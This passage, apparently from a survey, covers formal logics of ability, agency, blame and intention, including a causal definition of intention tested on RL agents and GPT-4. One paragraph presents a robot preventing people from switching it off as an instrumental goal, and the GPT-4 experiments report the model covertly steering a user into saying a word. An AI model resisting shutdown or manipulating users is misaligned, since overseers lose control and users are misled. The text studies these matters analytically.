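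Despite this proof, some classes of games remain decidable for coalitions with memory, as Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) show in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*. These include games with hierarchical observation, where we can rank the agents so that each sees at least as much as those below it.

### Approximations

In the hard cases, researchers can use methods that sometimes give no answer. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2021) presents a method that looks for parts of the model in which parts of the formula can be decided, and combines the results. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) splits a coalition's task into tasks for single members. Each member's strategy has to work under stated assumptions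 about the rest of the system, and the others have to make those assumptions true. This replaces an undecidable problem with several decidable ones that each take a lot of computation.

Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them*, start with a strategy that wins under full information and gradually remove its conflicts, which are pairs of states that look the same but get different actions. The resulting strategy may not guarantee a win, but their program can return the best one it has found so far at any time. It did well in tests where few states looked alike. In the safe example, all 1,000 locked states look alike, so removing every conflict would leave a strategy that always dials the same number.

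*Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) connects limited information with hyperproperties, which are properties of sets of runs of a system rather than of single runs. Uniformity is one such property because it requires an agent to act the same way in two runs that look the same to it. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (2025) concerns natural strategies, which must be simple enough for a person to follow, in settings where actions use up resources.

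Jamroga and colleagues (2016) compute two bounds on whether a coalition has an ability. The lower bound is a stricter condition, and if it is true, the coalition has the ability. The upper bound is a looser condition, and if it is false, the coalition lacks the ability. If the lower bound is false and the upper bound is true, the method gives no answer.

They tested it on a model in which a coercer tries to control how people vote. One question was whether he can ensure that a voter who escapes punishment has voted as he ordered. The exact check ran out of time with three voters. Both bounds were true in the model with four voters and over 50,000 states, so the answer there was yes. However, the lower bound is no use on two standard test problems in which players forget their own earlier actions.

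### When full information gives an upper bound

Full-information ability gives the upper bound when C's goal mentions no abilities, as in F open. Every uniform strategy is also a full-information strategy with the same outcomes, so if C can't guarantee the goal with full information, it can't do so with less. In the release example, a can't force the data out even though it knows the state, so a less informed agent with the same actions can't either.

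The bound may be far from the true value. With three tries at the safe, the agent would have a 100% chance of success if it had full information, but it has a 0.3% chance with the information it actually has.

Negation reverses the bound. The claim "a can't open the safe on the first try" is true of an agent that doesn't know the code, but a full-information check evaluates it as false. Such a check can therefore prove a negated claim but not refute it. Jamroga and colleagues handle this by swapping their two bounds at each negation.

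A negation can also be hidden inside a nested claim. Suppose that h can change the code without a seeing the new one, and consider

> ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X not ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open

which means that h can act so that a will then be unable to open the safe with one try. This is true, because a won't know the new code. On the full-information reading it is false, because for each code that h might set there is a number that opens the safe. Here the full-information check *underestimates* what h can do. Nested claims without a negation are safe. For instance, if h couldn't put a in a position to open the safe even with full information, h couldn't do so with less.

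The bound also depends on how we treat the other agents. Standard ATL limits only the coalition's members and lets everyone else do anything. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (Zhang, Song and Chen, 2018) points out that a positive result is then conclusive, but a negative one may not be if the other agents have limits too.

Suppose two people play matching pennies repeatedly, and player 2 has no memory and can't see the results. If she follows a fixed memoryless strategy, she has to show the same side every time. Player 1, who sees the results, can guarantee a match by the second round by copying what she showed in the first. In standard ATL he lacks this ability even with full information, because player 2 can switch sides. Zhang and colleagues instead build each agent's limits into the model, so the limits apply whether or not the agent is in the coalition.

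## Doing something, as distinct from being able to do it

When a request is pending in the release example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X not-p is true whether agent a is about to hold or send. The formula means that a *can* keep the data in, and ATL has no formula to say that a *is* keeping it in. Logics of "seeing to it that", or STIT, have an operator for this. The philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed in 1988 rewriting sentences about actions in a standard form, so that "Ishmael sailed on board the Pequod" becomes "Ishmael sees to it that Ishmael sailed on board the Pequod". *Logics of individual and collective intentionality* (Herzig and Lorini, 2009) describes STIT as distinguishing what an agent chooses from what it can choose.

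### Moments, histories and choices

STIT treats time as a tree that branches towards the future. The points of the tree are moments, and a history is one complete path through the tree. Several histories can pass through the same moment, so "the data will be out" may be true on one and false on another. We therefore evaluate a statement relative to both a moment and a history.

At each moment, an agent's options divide the histories that are still possible into non-overlapping groups. The agent acts by picking one group, which rules out the rest. It usually can't pick a single history, because other agents are choosing too.

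Four histories pass through the moment at which a request is pending:

| History | a | h | Result | Who sees to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sends | approves | out | only a and h together |
| 2 | sends | blocks | in | h, and the pair |
| 3 | holds | approves | in | a, and the pair |
| 4 | holds | blocks | in | a, h, and the pair |

Agent a chooses between the groups of histories {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while h chooses between {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The pair's choice is the overlap of the two chosen groups, which is always a single history.

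As in a concurrent game structure, any choice by one agent must be compatible with any choice by the others. *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency* (Broersen, Herzig and Troquard, 2006) reports that Belnap and his co-authors admitted this is a fierce constraint, but defended it by arguing that an agent who could take away another's options at the moment of choice would be as exotic as anything in quantum mechanics.

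### Two operators for doing

The last column of the table uses the Chellas operator, named after the logician Brian Chellas:

> [C cstit]φ is true on a history if and only if φ is true on every history in the group C is choosing.

When a sends and h approves, history 1 is the actual one. Agent a's group also contains history 2, where the data stays in, so a does not see to it that the data goes out. Neither does h, whose group also contains history 3, where the data stays in too. The pair's group contains only history 1, so the pair does see to it that the data goes out. Each could have prevented the release, a by holding and h by blocking.

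On history 4, each agent sees to it that the data stays in, and either choice alone would have been enough. On history 2, only the operator's choice keeps it in.

The Chellas operator also counts agents as seeing to whatever was going to happen anyway. Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, discusses a man who is thrown off a tall building and survives by landing on somebody, who dies. The man falls on every history that is still open, so by the Chellas definition he sees to it that he hits the other person. The deliberative operator excludes such cases:

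> [C dstit]φ is true if and only if [C cstit]φ is true and φ is false on at least one history through the moment.

In the release example both results are open, so the two operators agree on every row of the table.

Neither definition depends on what the agent wants or knows. As Broersen and colleagues note, Belnap stressed that STIT also applies to processes that choose at random. If agent a decides by tossing a coin and holds because of the result, a still sees to it that the data stays in.

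### Ability as possible doing

In STIT, □φ means that φ is true on every history through the moment, and ◇φ means that it is true on at least one. We can then write "C can see to it that φ" as ◇[C cstit]φ. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) calls this causal ability. It has the same pattern as Brown's "can". We can also put the deliberative operator after ◇, and the two versions differ on one of the laws that Kenny discussed:

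| Law | With the Chellas operator | With the deliberative operator |
|---|---|---|
| If C sees to it that p, C can see to it that p | yes | yes |
| If p, then C can see to it that p | no | no |
| If C can see to (p or q), C can see to p or can see to q | no | no |
| If C can see to p and can see to q, C can see to (p and q) | no | no |
| If C can see to p, C can see to (p or q) | yes | no |

The first two rows give two readings of "whoever does a thing is able to do it". Kenny's poor darts player hits the bull's-eye by luck, without seeing to it that he does, so his hit is a counterexample only to the second reading.

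Kenny's cards are a counterexample to the third, even with the deliberative operator, provided that Alice could also have left the pack alone.

The last row is consistent with Kenny's claim that the President has no power to bring it about that Moscow either is or isn't destroyed. The disjunction is true on every history, so nobody can deliberatively see to it. A logician who uses the deliberative operator has to give up monotonicity, a principle of coalition logic.

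We can also add an operator K for what an agent knows. The order of K and ◇ then distinguishes knowing that some choice works (K◇) from knowing which one does (◇K), as in the example of the safe. In an example from Herzig and Lorini, someone can press a switch or do nothing, but can't see whether the light is already on. Here K◇[i cstit]X on is true and ◇K[i cstit]X on is false.

### Translating coalition logic and ATL

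Coalition logic fits into STIT by a simple translation, which Broersen and colleagues had given in an earlier paper. The formula [C]φ, "C can guarantee φ in the next state", becomes

> ◇[C cstit]X φ

with φ itself translated in the same way. A letter p becomes □p, because in coalition logic its truth depends only on the state, whereas in STIT it can also depend on the history.

Herzig and Lorini show that the translation needs the X. Suppose an automatic door will be open at the next moment whatever anybody does, and a will then be able to close it. Coalition logic can describe this without contradiction. Without X, the translation is contradictory, because it implies that the door is open on every history and that a can see to it that the door is not open at that same moment.

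Translating ATL into STIT requires strategies, which in STIT select histories through a series of choices. Broersen and colleagues translate ATL's ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ as a single operator from John Horty's work, read as "it is strategically possible that C sees to it that". They prove that an ATL formula is true somewhere in some model if and only if its translation is.

One step of the proof turns an ATL model into a tree on which each agent's choices don't overlap. In the release example, both *send* and *hold* can lead to q2, so a's choices overlap. Making one copy of q2 for each combination of actions that leads to it removes the overlap. This gives histories 2, 3 and 4, and doesn't change the truth value of any ATL formula.

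The proof needs two assumptions that the original STIT theory doesn't make. Time must proceed in steps, and the choices of all the agents must together determine the next moment. Broersen and colleagues consider both harmless. Computer scientists usually model time in steps, and a modeller can represent chance by adding "nature" as another agent.

Philosophers of action and computer scientists had therefore arrived at the same concept of choice from different starting points. STIT comes from philosophy, but it belongs with the strategic tradition rather than the "mentalistic" one because its agents need no beliefs, desires or intentions. Compared with "a can keep the data in", "agent a sees to it that the data stays in" adds information about what a chose, but not about a's reasons for choosing it.

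Broersen and colleagues doubt that a translation in the other direction exists. The sentence "Agent a is keeping the data in" is true on histories 3 and 4 and false on histories 1 and 2, but an ATL formula has only one truth value at the moment all four histories share.

Broersen (2010) argues in *CTL.STIT* that engineers need statements about what an agent is doing to use as conditions. For example, they may want to check that if agent 1 is keeping a communication channel open, agents 2 and 3 can reach an agreement. Everyday abilities often depend on similar conditions. A person can open a door, for instance, only if nobody is holding it shut from the other side.

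It is harder to define what it means for an agent to be *carrying out* a strategy. Suppose that requests keep arriving, and that on the actual history a always holds and h always approves. Agent a may be following the rule "always hold", which guarantees that the data never gets out, or the rule "hold until h first blocks a request, then send", which doesn't. Both rules fit this history, so the history alone doesn't determine whether a is seeing to it that the data never gets out. Broersen solves this by evaluating formulas at a state, a history and a list of the strategies that the agents are following.

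The added expressive power makes validity harder to decide. Herzig and Lorini cite a proof that when STIT covers coalitions and there are at least three agents, no program can decide for every formula whether it is valid. For coalition logic, that problem is hard but solvable.

### The power to have prevented it

Asking who saw to a release is too narrow a way to determine who is responsible for it, because only the pair saw to it. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, instead call a coalition C blameworthy for φ if φ is true and C had a joint action that would have prevented φ whatever the others did.

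Their example is a shooting in California in which a four-year-old accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin. In their model, the girl's grandfather could either hide his gun or leave it exposed. Hiding it would have guaranteed that she lived, whereas if he left it exposed, she could either live or die. So he didn't see to it that she died, but he is blameworthy because he could have prevented her death.

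After a release, a and h are each blameworthy in this sense, although neither alone saw to it. Conversely, on history 3, a sees to it that the data stays in but isn't blameworthy for that result, even if the data should have gone out, because it had no action that guaranteed release.

Herzig and Lorini use a weaker test for "could have prevented", which requires only that the others' actual choices did not guarantee φ. Suppose two people look after a plant that survives only if exactly one of them waters it. Both water it, and it dies. Each could have saved it by not watering it, given what the other did, so both pass this test. But neither had an action that was sure to save it whatever the other did, so Naumov and Tao would blame the two as a group but neither individually.

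Naumov and Tao's definition also implies that if a coalition is blameworthy, so is every larger coalition containing it, even one that adds an uninvolved bystander. They defend this in a second paper, *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), by pointing out that people often blame a group without meaning that every member contributed.

Naumov and Tao's paper mainly adds knowledge to the original definition of blame. Suppose a truck with failed brakes is approaching an intersection, and a driver is about to cross its path. She can avoid a collision either by slowing down or by speeding up, depending on the truck's speed, which she doesn't know. She slows down and they collide. Under the original definition she is to blame, because speeding up would have prevented the collision, but a court probably wouldn't blame her. Naumov and Tao therefore require that the same action would have prevented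 the collision in every situation the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. Under this definition the driver is not to blame, but a self-driving car would be if it had received the truck's exact speed by radio and slowed down anyway.

### Degrees of guilty mind

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*) as well as a guilty act. Broersen starts from the grades of culpability in American law. In decreasing order, these are acting purposefully, knowingly, recklessly and negligently, followed by strict liability, for which the person's state of mind is irrelevant. He represents "a knowingly sees to it that φ" as K[a]φ, where [a]φ means that a's present choice guarantees φ in the next state. He then defines several duties by what would violate them.

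Suppose that a has a duty to keep the data in. It sends, knowing the release rule but not what h is choosing:

| Broersen's grade | a violates the duty if | Violation when a sends? |
|---|---|---|
| strict liability | it doesn't see to it that the data stays in | yes |
| recklessly | it doesn't *knowingly* see to it that the data stays in | yes |
| between recklessly and knowingly | it knows that it isn't seeing to it that the data stays in | yes |
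| knowingly | it knowingly sees to it that the data goes out | no |

These answers are the same whether h approves or blocks, because they depend on the risk that a takes. The last answer is "no" even if a was hoping for a release, since an agent can't knowingly guarantee what it doesn't guarantee. If a could see that h had already approved, it would violate this duty too by sending. When they choose simultaneously, neither agent can violate it, even when together they release the data. Broersen defines knowledge and duties only for single agents and leaves groups to future work.

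Broersen's formula for recklessness seems too strict. He gives the example of a train passenger who doesn't know that she has a dangerous disease, sits next to a man and fatally infects him. She violates the "reckless" duty because she doesn't knowingly see to it that he stays healthy. Anyone who violates the strict duty also violates the "reckless" one, because nobody can do knowingly what they don't do at all. The grade in between, which Broersen found while working out the formulas, is closer to the legal idea of consciously taking a risk. The passenger doesn't violate the duty in that grade, because as far as she knows, sitting there is harmless.

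The passenger example also shows that someone can be blameworthy without having a guilty mind. Suppose the passenger could have sat in an empty carriage, where she wouldn't have infected the man whether or not she was ill. Sitting there would have prevented the infection in every situation she considered possible, so she is blameworthy even under Naumov and Tao's revised definition. That definition requires that she could have identified a safe action, but not that she suspected she needed one.

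The cases differ in which conditions they meet:

| Case | Saw to the harm | Could have prevented it | Had an action she or it could know was safe | Knowingly saw to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, when the data goes out | no | yes | yes | no |
| driver who doesn't know the truck's speed | yes | yes | no | no |
| infected passenger | yes | yes | yes | no |
| self-driving car that knows the truck's speed | yes | yes | yes | yes |

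None of these columns records what anyone was trying to achieve. Broersen sets aside the most serious grade, acting purposefully, because his logic has no operator for goals or intentions. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) adds one, along with operators for knowledge, belief and obligation. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) also includes intentions, and requires that an agent's present intentions be mutually compatible and known to the agent.

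Even the release example needs such an operator. Suppose one version of a sends because it wants the data released, and another sends only to test the operator's check. If both know the same facts and h approves, they get the same answers in every column, but only the first released the data on purpose.

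## Intention in modal logic and in causal models

If agent a sends because it wants the data out, its intention is different than if it sends only to test the operator's check. Logicians usually treat intentions as commitments and model them with possible worlds. A newer approach uses causal models to identify which outcomes were among the agent's reasons for its choice.

### Intentions as commitments

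The logical work on intention starts from the ideas of the philosopher Michael Bratman. In a passage that Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) quote in their lecture slides, he compares wanting to play basketball this afternoon with intending to. The desire has to compete with his other desires, but once he intends to play, the matter is settled. When the afternoon comes, he normally plays without weighing the pros and cons again.

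Bratman gave intentions three roles in later planning. An intention sets the agent the problem of finding a way to carry it out. It rules out conflicting plans. It leads the agent to keep track of its attempts and try again if they fail. If agent a intends to release the data by Friday, it has to work out how to get h's approval, it won't adopt a plan to delete the data on Thursday, and it will probably send again after a block.

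These roles help separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled and expects it to hurt. She looks for a dentist, keeps the afternoon free and makes a new appointment if the dentist cancels. But she doesn't try to make sure that the filling hurts, she accepts an anaesthetic, and she won't go back if the treatment turns out to be painless. The pain is a side effect, and a good formal account of intention should classify it as one.

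### Cohen and Levesque's definition

*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) explains that some logics treat intention as a basic operator, while others define it from simpler notions. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) takes the second approach, using possible worlds that are each a complete course of events. An agent believes φ if φ is true in every world it considers possible. From these worlds, the agent chooses the ones it wants to be in, and it has φ as a goal if φ is true in every chosen world.

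The definition of intention then has four steps:

1. **Goal.** In all of the agent's chosen worlds, φ is eventually true.
2. **Something still to achieve.** The agent believes that φ is not true yet.
3. **Persistence.** The agent keeps the goal at least until it believes that φ is true or that φ never will be. A goal that meets these three conditions is a persistent goal.
4. **Intention.** An agent intends to do an action if it has a persistent goal of having done that action, immediately after believing that it was about to do it.

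The belief in the last step excludes accidents. Suppose that a has the persistent goal of having sent a file, and a bug sends the file while a is doing something else. Then a hasn't carried out an intention to send the file, because a didn't believe it was about to do so.

Cohen and Levesque call an agent with such a goal fanatically committed. They also define a weaker commitment that depends on a further condition, such as a reason for having the goal. If agent a wants to release the data only because a client asked for it, a may drop the goal once it believes the client has withdrawn the request.

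The definition refers to the agent's beliefs about success but not to its actual power. The chosen worlds must be among those the agent considers possible, so it can't have a goal that it believes is unattainable. But it can be wrong about what is attainable. An agent a that is certain of h's approval can intend to get the data out even if h is going to block every request. Conversely, if a wrongly believes that the data will go out whatever it does, it can't have the goal of keeping the data in, although it could do so by holding.

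### Belief, goal and intention worlds

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic attitude, on a par with belief and desire. They follow Bratman, who saw intentions as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out and denied that intentions can be reduced to beliefs and desires.

Rao and Georgeff's possible worlds are branching trees, like time in STIT. The branches within one tree show what may happen depending on what agents choose, and several trees together represent an agent's uncertainty about what the world is like. They compare this with a decision tree, in which some forks represent choices and others represent chance. In their logic, each chance outcome has its own world, and the forks represent only choices.

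Each agent has three sets of these worlds. Its belief worlds are the ones it considers possible. Its goal worlds contain the futures it desires, and its intention worlds contain the futures it has committed to pursuing. (Rao and Georgeff use the term "goals" because desires can conflict, whereas the desires an agent has chosen to pursue must be consistent.) As before, an agent believes, wants or intends φ if φ is true in all the corresponding worlds.

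For every belief world, there must be a goal world that we can get by cutting branches off the belief world, and for every goal world, there must be an intention world that we can get in the same way. An agent thus narrows the futures it believes are open, first to those it wants and then to those it will pursue.

It follows that if an agent intends φ to come about, it believes that φ comes about on at least one branch. Rao and Georgeff allow the agent to count events that other agents bring about, so the belief is closer to ⟨⟨a,h⟩⟩F p, "a and h together can get the data out", than to ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p. Agent a can therefore intend a release without believing that it can guarantee one, and its belief that a release is possible may be false.

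Rao and Georgeff also separate trying from succeeding. They add an axiom that an agent that intends to do a basic action does it, but the environment determines whether the attempt succeeds. For example, a failed bank robbery leaves the world in a different state from both a successful robbery and no attempt at all.

Cohen and Levesque built persistence into the definition of intention. Rao and Georgeff leave it out and describe it separately, as a strategy for keeping or dropping intentions:

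| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| blind | it believes that it has succeeded |
| single-minded | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is an option |
| open-minded | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal |

Suppose the owner of the data announces a permanent ban on releases, and a believes her. If a is single-minded, it gives up its intention to release the data, but if it is blindly committed, it keeps that intention. An open-minded agent might have given it up earlier, for example because the client had lost interest.

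Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent inevitably comes to believe that it has succeeded, and inevitably does succeed if its beliefs are true. The proof depends on another axiom, that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only by coming to believe that it has succeeded, so the axioms rule out the case in which a keeps trying while h keeps blocking it. The result therefore doesn't show that intending something gives an agent the power to do it. Rao and Georgeff admit that the proof doesn't use the connection between intention and action, so it would work even if the agent never acted on its intentions.

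They then prove a more useful theorem about a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions. If the agent continues to believe after each action that it can still succeed, it will eventually believe that it has succeeded. They say it is reasonable to expect such beliefs to persist in a world without surprises, but in the release example the operator's next decision could be a surprise.

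### The filling and the pain

Suppose the patient is certain that a filling always hurts. In Cohen and Levesque's system, all of her chosen worlds are worlds she considers possible, so fillings hurt in all of them. She gets the filling in every chosen world, so she also has pain in every chosen world. By the definition of a goal, pain is one of her goals. For the same reason, everything she regards as inevitable is one of her goals, including that the sun will rise tomorrow.

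In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque argue that an agent still need not intend every side effect it foresees, because it intends only persistent goals, which it keeps until it believes they have been achieved or never can be. If the patient learns of an anaesthetic that works, she stops having pain as a goal, although she doesn't believe that she has already felt it or that she never could. So pain was never a persistent goal, and she didn't intend it.

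Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if she stops being certain that the filling will hurt. If she stays certain, she keeps pain as a goal for as long as she keeps the filling as a goal, and the definition can't distinguish the two. That seems wrong, because whether she intends the pain shouldn't depend on whether somebody tells her about an anaesthetic.

Their own solution is to allow goal and intention worlds that don't come from any belief world. The constraints require a goal world for each belief world, but not the other way round. A small model of the patient could look like this:

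| World | What can happen in it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | a painful filling, or staying at home without either | the only world she believes possible |
| g1 | a painful filling | goal world, cut down from b1 |
| g2 | a painless filling | extra goal world |

She gets a filling in both goal worlds but feels pain in only one, so the filling is a goal and the pain is not. Her intention worlds can have the same contents as g1 and g2, in which case she intends the filling but not the pain. This holds however firmly she believes that the filling will hurt, and she can still use that belief when planning, for instance by bringing a strong painkiller.

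Goals in Herzig and Lorini's extension of STIT are closer to Cohen and Levesque's. Herzig and Lorini add an operator for what an agent wants, and require the worlds it wants to be compatible with what it knows. A patient who knows that the filling will hurt therefore also wants the pain, at least in the operator's technical sense.

Rao and Georgeff's extra worlds allow the patient not to intend the pain, but they don't require it. The logic has no test for whether a world like g2 belongs in the model, so we have to know what she intends before we can draw it. The patient may also believe that she can't have a filling without opening her mouth, and an extra world in which she has one with her mouth closed would let her intend the filling without intending to open her mouth. But someone who intends an end and knows that it requires a certain step normally intends that step as well. The agent's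 beliefs alone don't distinguish necessary steps from unwanted side effects, since both always accompany the end.

Logical consequences also remain a problem. In Rao and Georgeff's system, an agent intends every logical truth, for example that the data either will or won't go out. They mention that a weaker modal logic could partly solve this, but they keep the more traditional one.

### Intending to do and intending that

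So far we have not distinguished intending to *send* the data from intending *that the data be out*. The first intention is about an action, while the second is about a state of the world. An agent can intend that the data be out without having decided how to make that happen.

Cohen and Levesque define the two separately. To intend that a state hold, an agent must have a persistent goal of having brought it about by some course of action, which it need not have chosen yet. Just before it acts, it must believe it is about to do something that will bring the state about. The state must also not come about in a way the agent wanted to avoid.

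This definition is strict, because believing something means that it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Suppose a knows that it will always have to send without being sure of h's choice. Then it knows that it will never be certain of a release just before it sends. It can intend to send, and it can have the persistent goal that the data be out, but under this definition it can't intend that the data be out. In ordinary usage, though, we would usually say that a footballer who shoots from thirty metres intends to score, even if she knows that she will probably miss, although some people may prefer to say that she only intends to try.

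In Rao and Georgeff's system, an agent can intend that any statement be true, including statements about its own beliefs and future intentions. But the axiom that takes an agent from intention to action covers only basic actions. For example, if a intends to send the data, the axiom implies that a sends it, but if a intends that the data be out, the axiom implies nothing about a's next action until a has chosen a way to get the data out.

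The difference matters even more for groups. Following Bratman, Herzig and Lorini distinguish a joint *goal* from a joint *plan*. Two agents have a joint goal if each wants them to bring about a result together and it is common knowledge that each wants this, meaning that both know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. A joint plan also requires both to want the same combination of actions.

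In the earlier plant example, the plant survives only if exactly one of two people waters it. Even if both want to keep it alive and each knows that the other does too, they may both water it and kill it if they haven't agreed on who will water it. A joint plan, such as "you water it and I leave it alone", removes the problem. In the release example, agents with a joint goal of getting the data out need no such agreement if they know the release rule, because only one combination of actions leads to a release.

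### Intended outcomes as reasons for a choice

The logics above describe intention in terms of beliefs and goals, which we can't simply look up in a trained AI system. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object that such frameworks usually take intention as given and don't combine easily with statistical learning. Ward and colleagues start instead from an agent's reasons for choosing one action over another.

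Their basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

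Ward and colleagues formalize this with structural causal influence models. Such a model is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a rule for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. One variable is the agent's decision. Others are chance variables, such as whether the car survives, and utility variables, which measure how good the result is for the agent. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing its decision based on what it observes. Random background factors determine everything else, and a setting assigns a value to every one of these factors.

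Suppose that the agent follows policy π. It intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O in a setting e if we can find

- a set of variables Y that includes O,
- for each variable in Y, a set of settings, which must include e if the variable is in O, and
- an alternative policy π′ that the agent could have followed,

such that

> π has no higher expected utility than π′ would have if, in the chosen settings, the variables in Y took the values they have under π.

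The chosen sets must also be minimal, meaning that removing any variable or setting from them would make this condition false. Otherwise, we could freely add side effects to Y. Y can be larger than O so that the definition covers actions done for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, and wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. She intends all three outcomes, but she doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter.

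We can apply the definition to the patient. Suppose that the filling is worth 10 to her and the pain costs her 3, so going to the dentist is worth 7 and staying at home is worth 0. We now ask what staying at home would be worth if some of the results of going were guaranteed anyway:

| Guaranteed result | Value of staying at home | At least 7? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no |
| pain | −3 | no |
| filling | 10 | yes |
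| filling and pain | 7 | yes, but the filling alone is enough |

The smallest set that works contains only the filling, so she intends the filling but not the pain, however certain she is that it will hurt. This time the answer follows from her preferences, and we don't need to add any worlds by hand.

The definition can also give less obvious answers. Suppose the dentist gives her a sticker that is worth 1 to her. Going is now worth 8, but staying at home with a guaranteed filling is still worth 10, so the sticker is a welcome extra that she doesn't intend. If the filling were painless, going would be worth 11, more than staying at home with a guaranteed filling, so she would count as intending to get both the filling and the sticker. This is defensible, because a painless visit would be worth making for the sticker alone.

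Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram contains a path of arrows from the decision through that outcome to a utility variable. The agent must be able to influence the outcome, and the outcome must matter to the agent. This graphical criterion excludes Alice's car, which has no effect on Bob's utility. Such a path is necessary but not sufficient for intention. The patient's pain lies on one, because going to the dentist causes it and it lowers her utility, yet she doesn't intend it. Ward and colleagues also prove a weaker converse, that for any diagram with such a path, some way of filling in the numbers and rules makes the outcome intended.

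The criterion also applies to means. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the machine and prevent people from switching it off before it finishes. If any of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could skip it, so it intends each of them. AI safety researchers call such steps instrumental goals, and worry that systems with different final goals would all resist being switched off. Unlike Rao and Georgeff's logic, this definition separates necessary steps from side effects.

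Like the logical definitions, this one depends on what the agent believes, because the diagram represents the world as the agent sees it. Ward and colleagues discuss a well-known example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't believe the pedestrian is his uncle, so he doesn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over. Cohen and Levesque's definition gives the same answer, since Louis doesn't believe he is about to kill his uncle.

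In the release example, suppose that the data being out is worth 1 to a, and that a believes h approves half of all requests, so sending is worth one half. Holding would be worth just as much if the data went out anyway whenever h approves. So a intends the release in the settings where h approves. Unlike Cohen and Levesque's definition, this one doesn't require a to be certain of success. The

 answer would be the same if a believed that h approved only one request in a hundred. This is an advantage for legal purposes. The researcher Hal Ashton has proposed that legal definitions of intent should not require an intended result to be likely, since otherwise people could attempt unlikely crimes without intending them.

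An agent can also intend an outcome that it has no power to produce. Even if h blocks every request, agent a still intends a release as long as it believes that h sometimes approves. But it must believe that its choice makes a difference. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a program that recommends videos and gets a reward for every hour that somebody watches. Sometimes the viewer falls asleep with the app running. The program can't influence this, so it doesn't intend the extra hours. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner counts only the best possible outcome as intended, so if a sleeping viewer is the best outcome for the program, the program does intend it.

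### Inferring intentions from behaviour

We rarely know what an AI system believes or values, so Ward and colleagues add a second definition that uses only behaviour. It has the same structure, but replaces the comparison of utilities with a test of whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. If it does, and no smaller set of guaranteed outcomes would have this effect, the agent "behaviourally intends" the outcome.

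This can distinguish the two versions of agent a:

| What we guarantee | a wants the data out | a is testing the operator's check |
|---|---|---|
| the data is public anyway | stops sending | still sends |
| a finds out anyway whether the check works | still sends | stops sending |

The table assumes that agent a sends only when sending is better for it than holding. An agent that kept sending from habit would wrongly appear to have some further aim. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses the best policy after every possible change to its environment, and departs from its alternative policy only when it gains by doing so. Few real systems meet both conditions exactly.

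Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural definition to published results on CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid obstacles to collect a coin. The players are programs trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. One program was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022) put the coin directly in front of it, it still continued to the end. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change the program's policy, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the same definition it had intended to get the coin.

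Both programs collect the coin in the standard game, so their scores there wouldn't reveal the difference. The full definition requires checking every combination of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues note nobody can do, so the test on the first program supports only the conclusion that the coin alone wasn't a sufficient reason for what the program did.

They then tried the method on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They gave it a situation, changed the prompt so that some outcome was already certain, and checked whether the meaning of its answer changed.

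| What GPT-4 did at first | What the new prompt guaranteed | What GPT-4 did then |
|---|---|---|
| told a user with a suspected heart attack, who had asked about chewing aspirin, to call for help | an ambulance was on its way | recommended aspirin |
| hinted at a yellow fruit, because its instructions were to make the user say "banana" | the user had said "banana" | stopped hinting |
| the same | the user had said "apple" | kept hinting |
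| translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 | the user already knew how to make C-4 | refused to translate |

By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the first user to get medical help and the second to say "banana" but not "apple". Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, hinted at monkeys, and moved on to bananas once the user said it. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that getting the user to say "monkey" was an instrumental goal.

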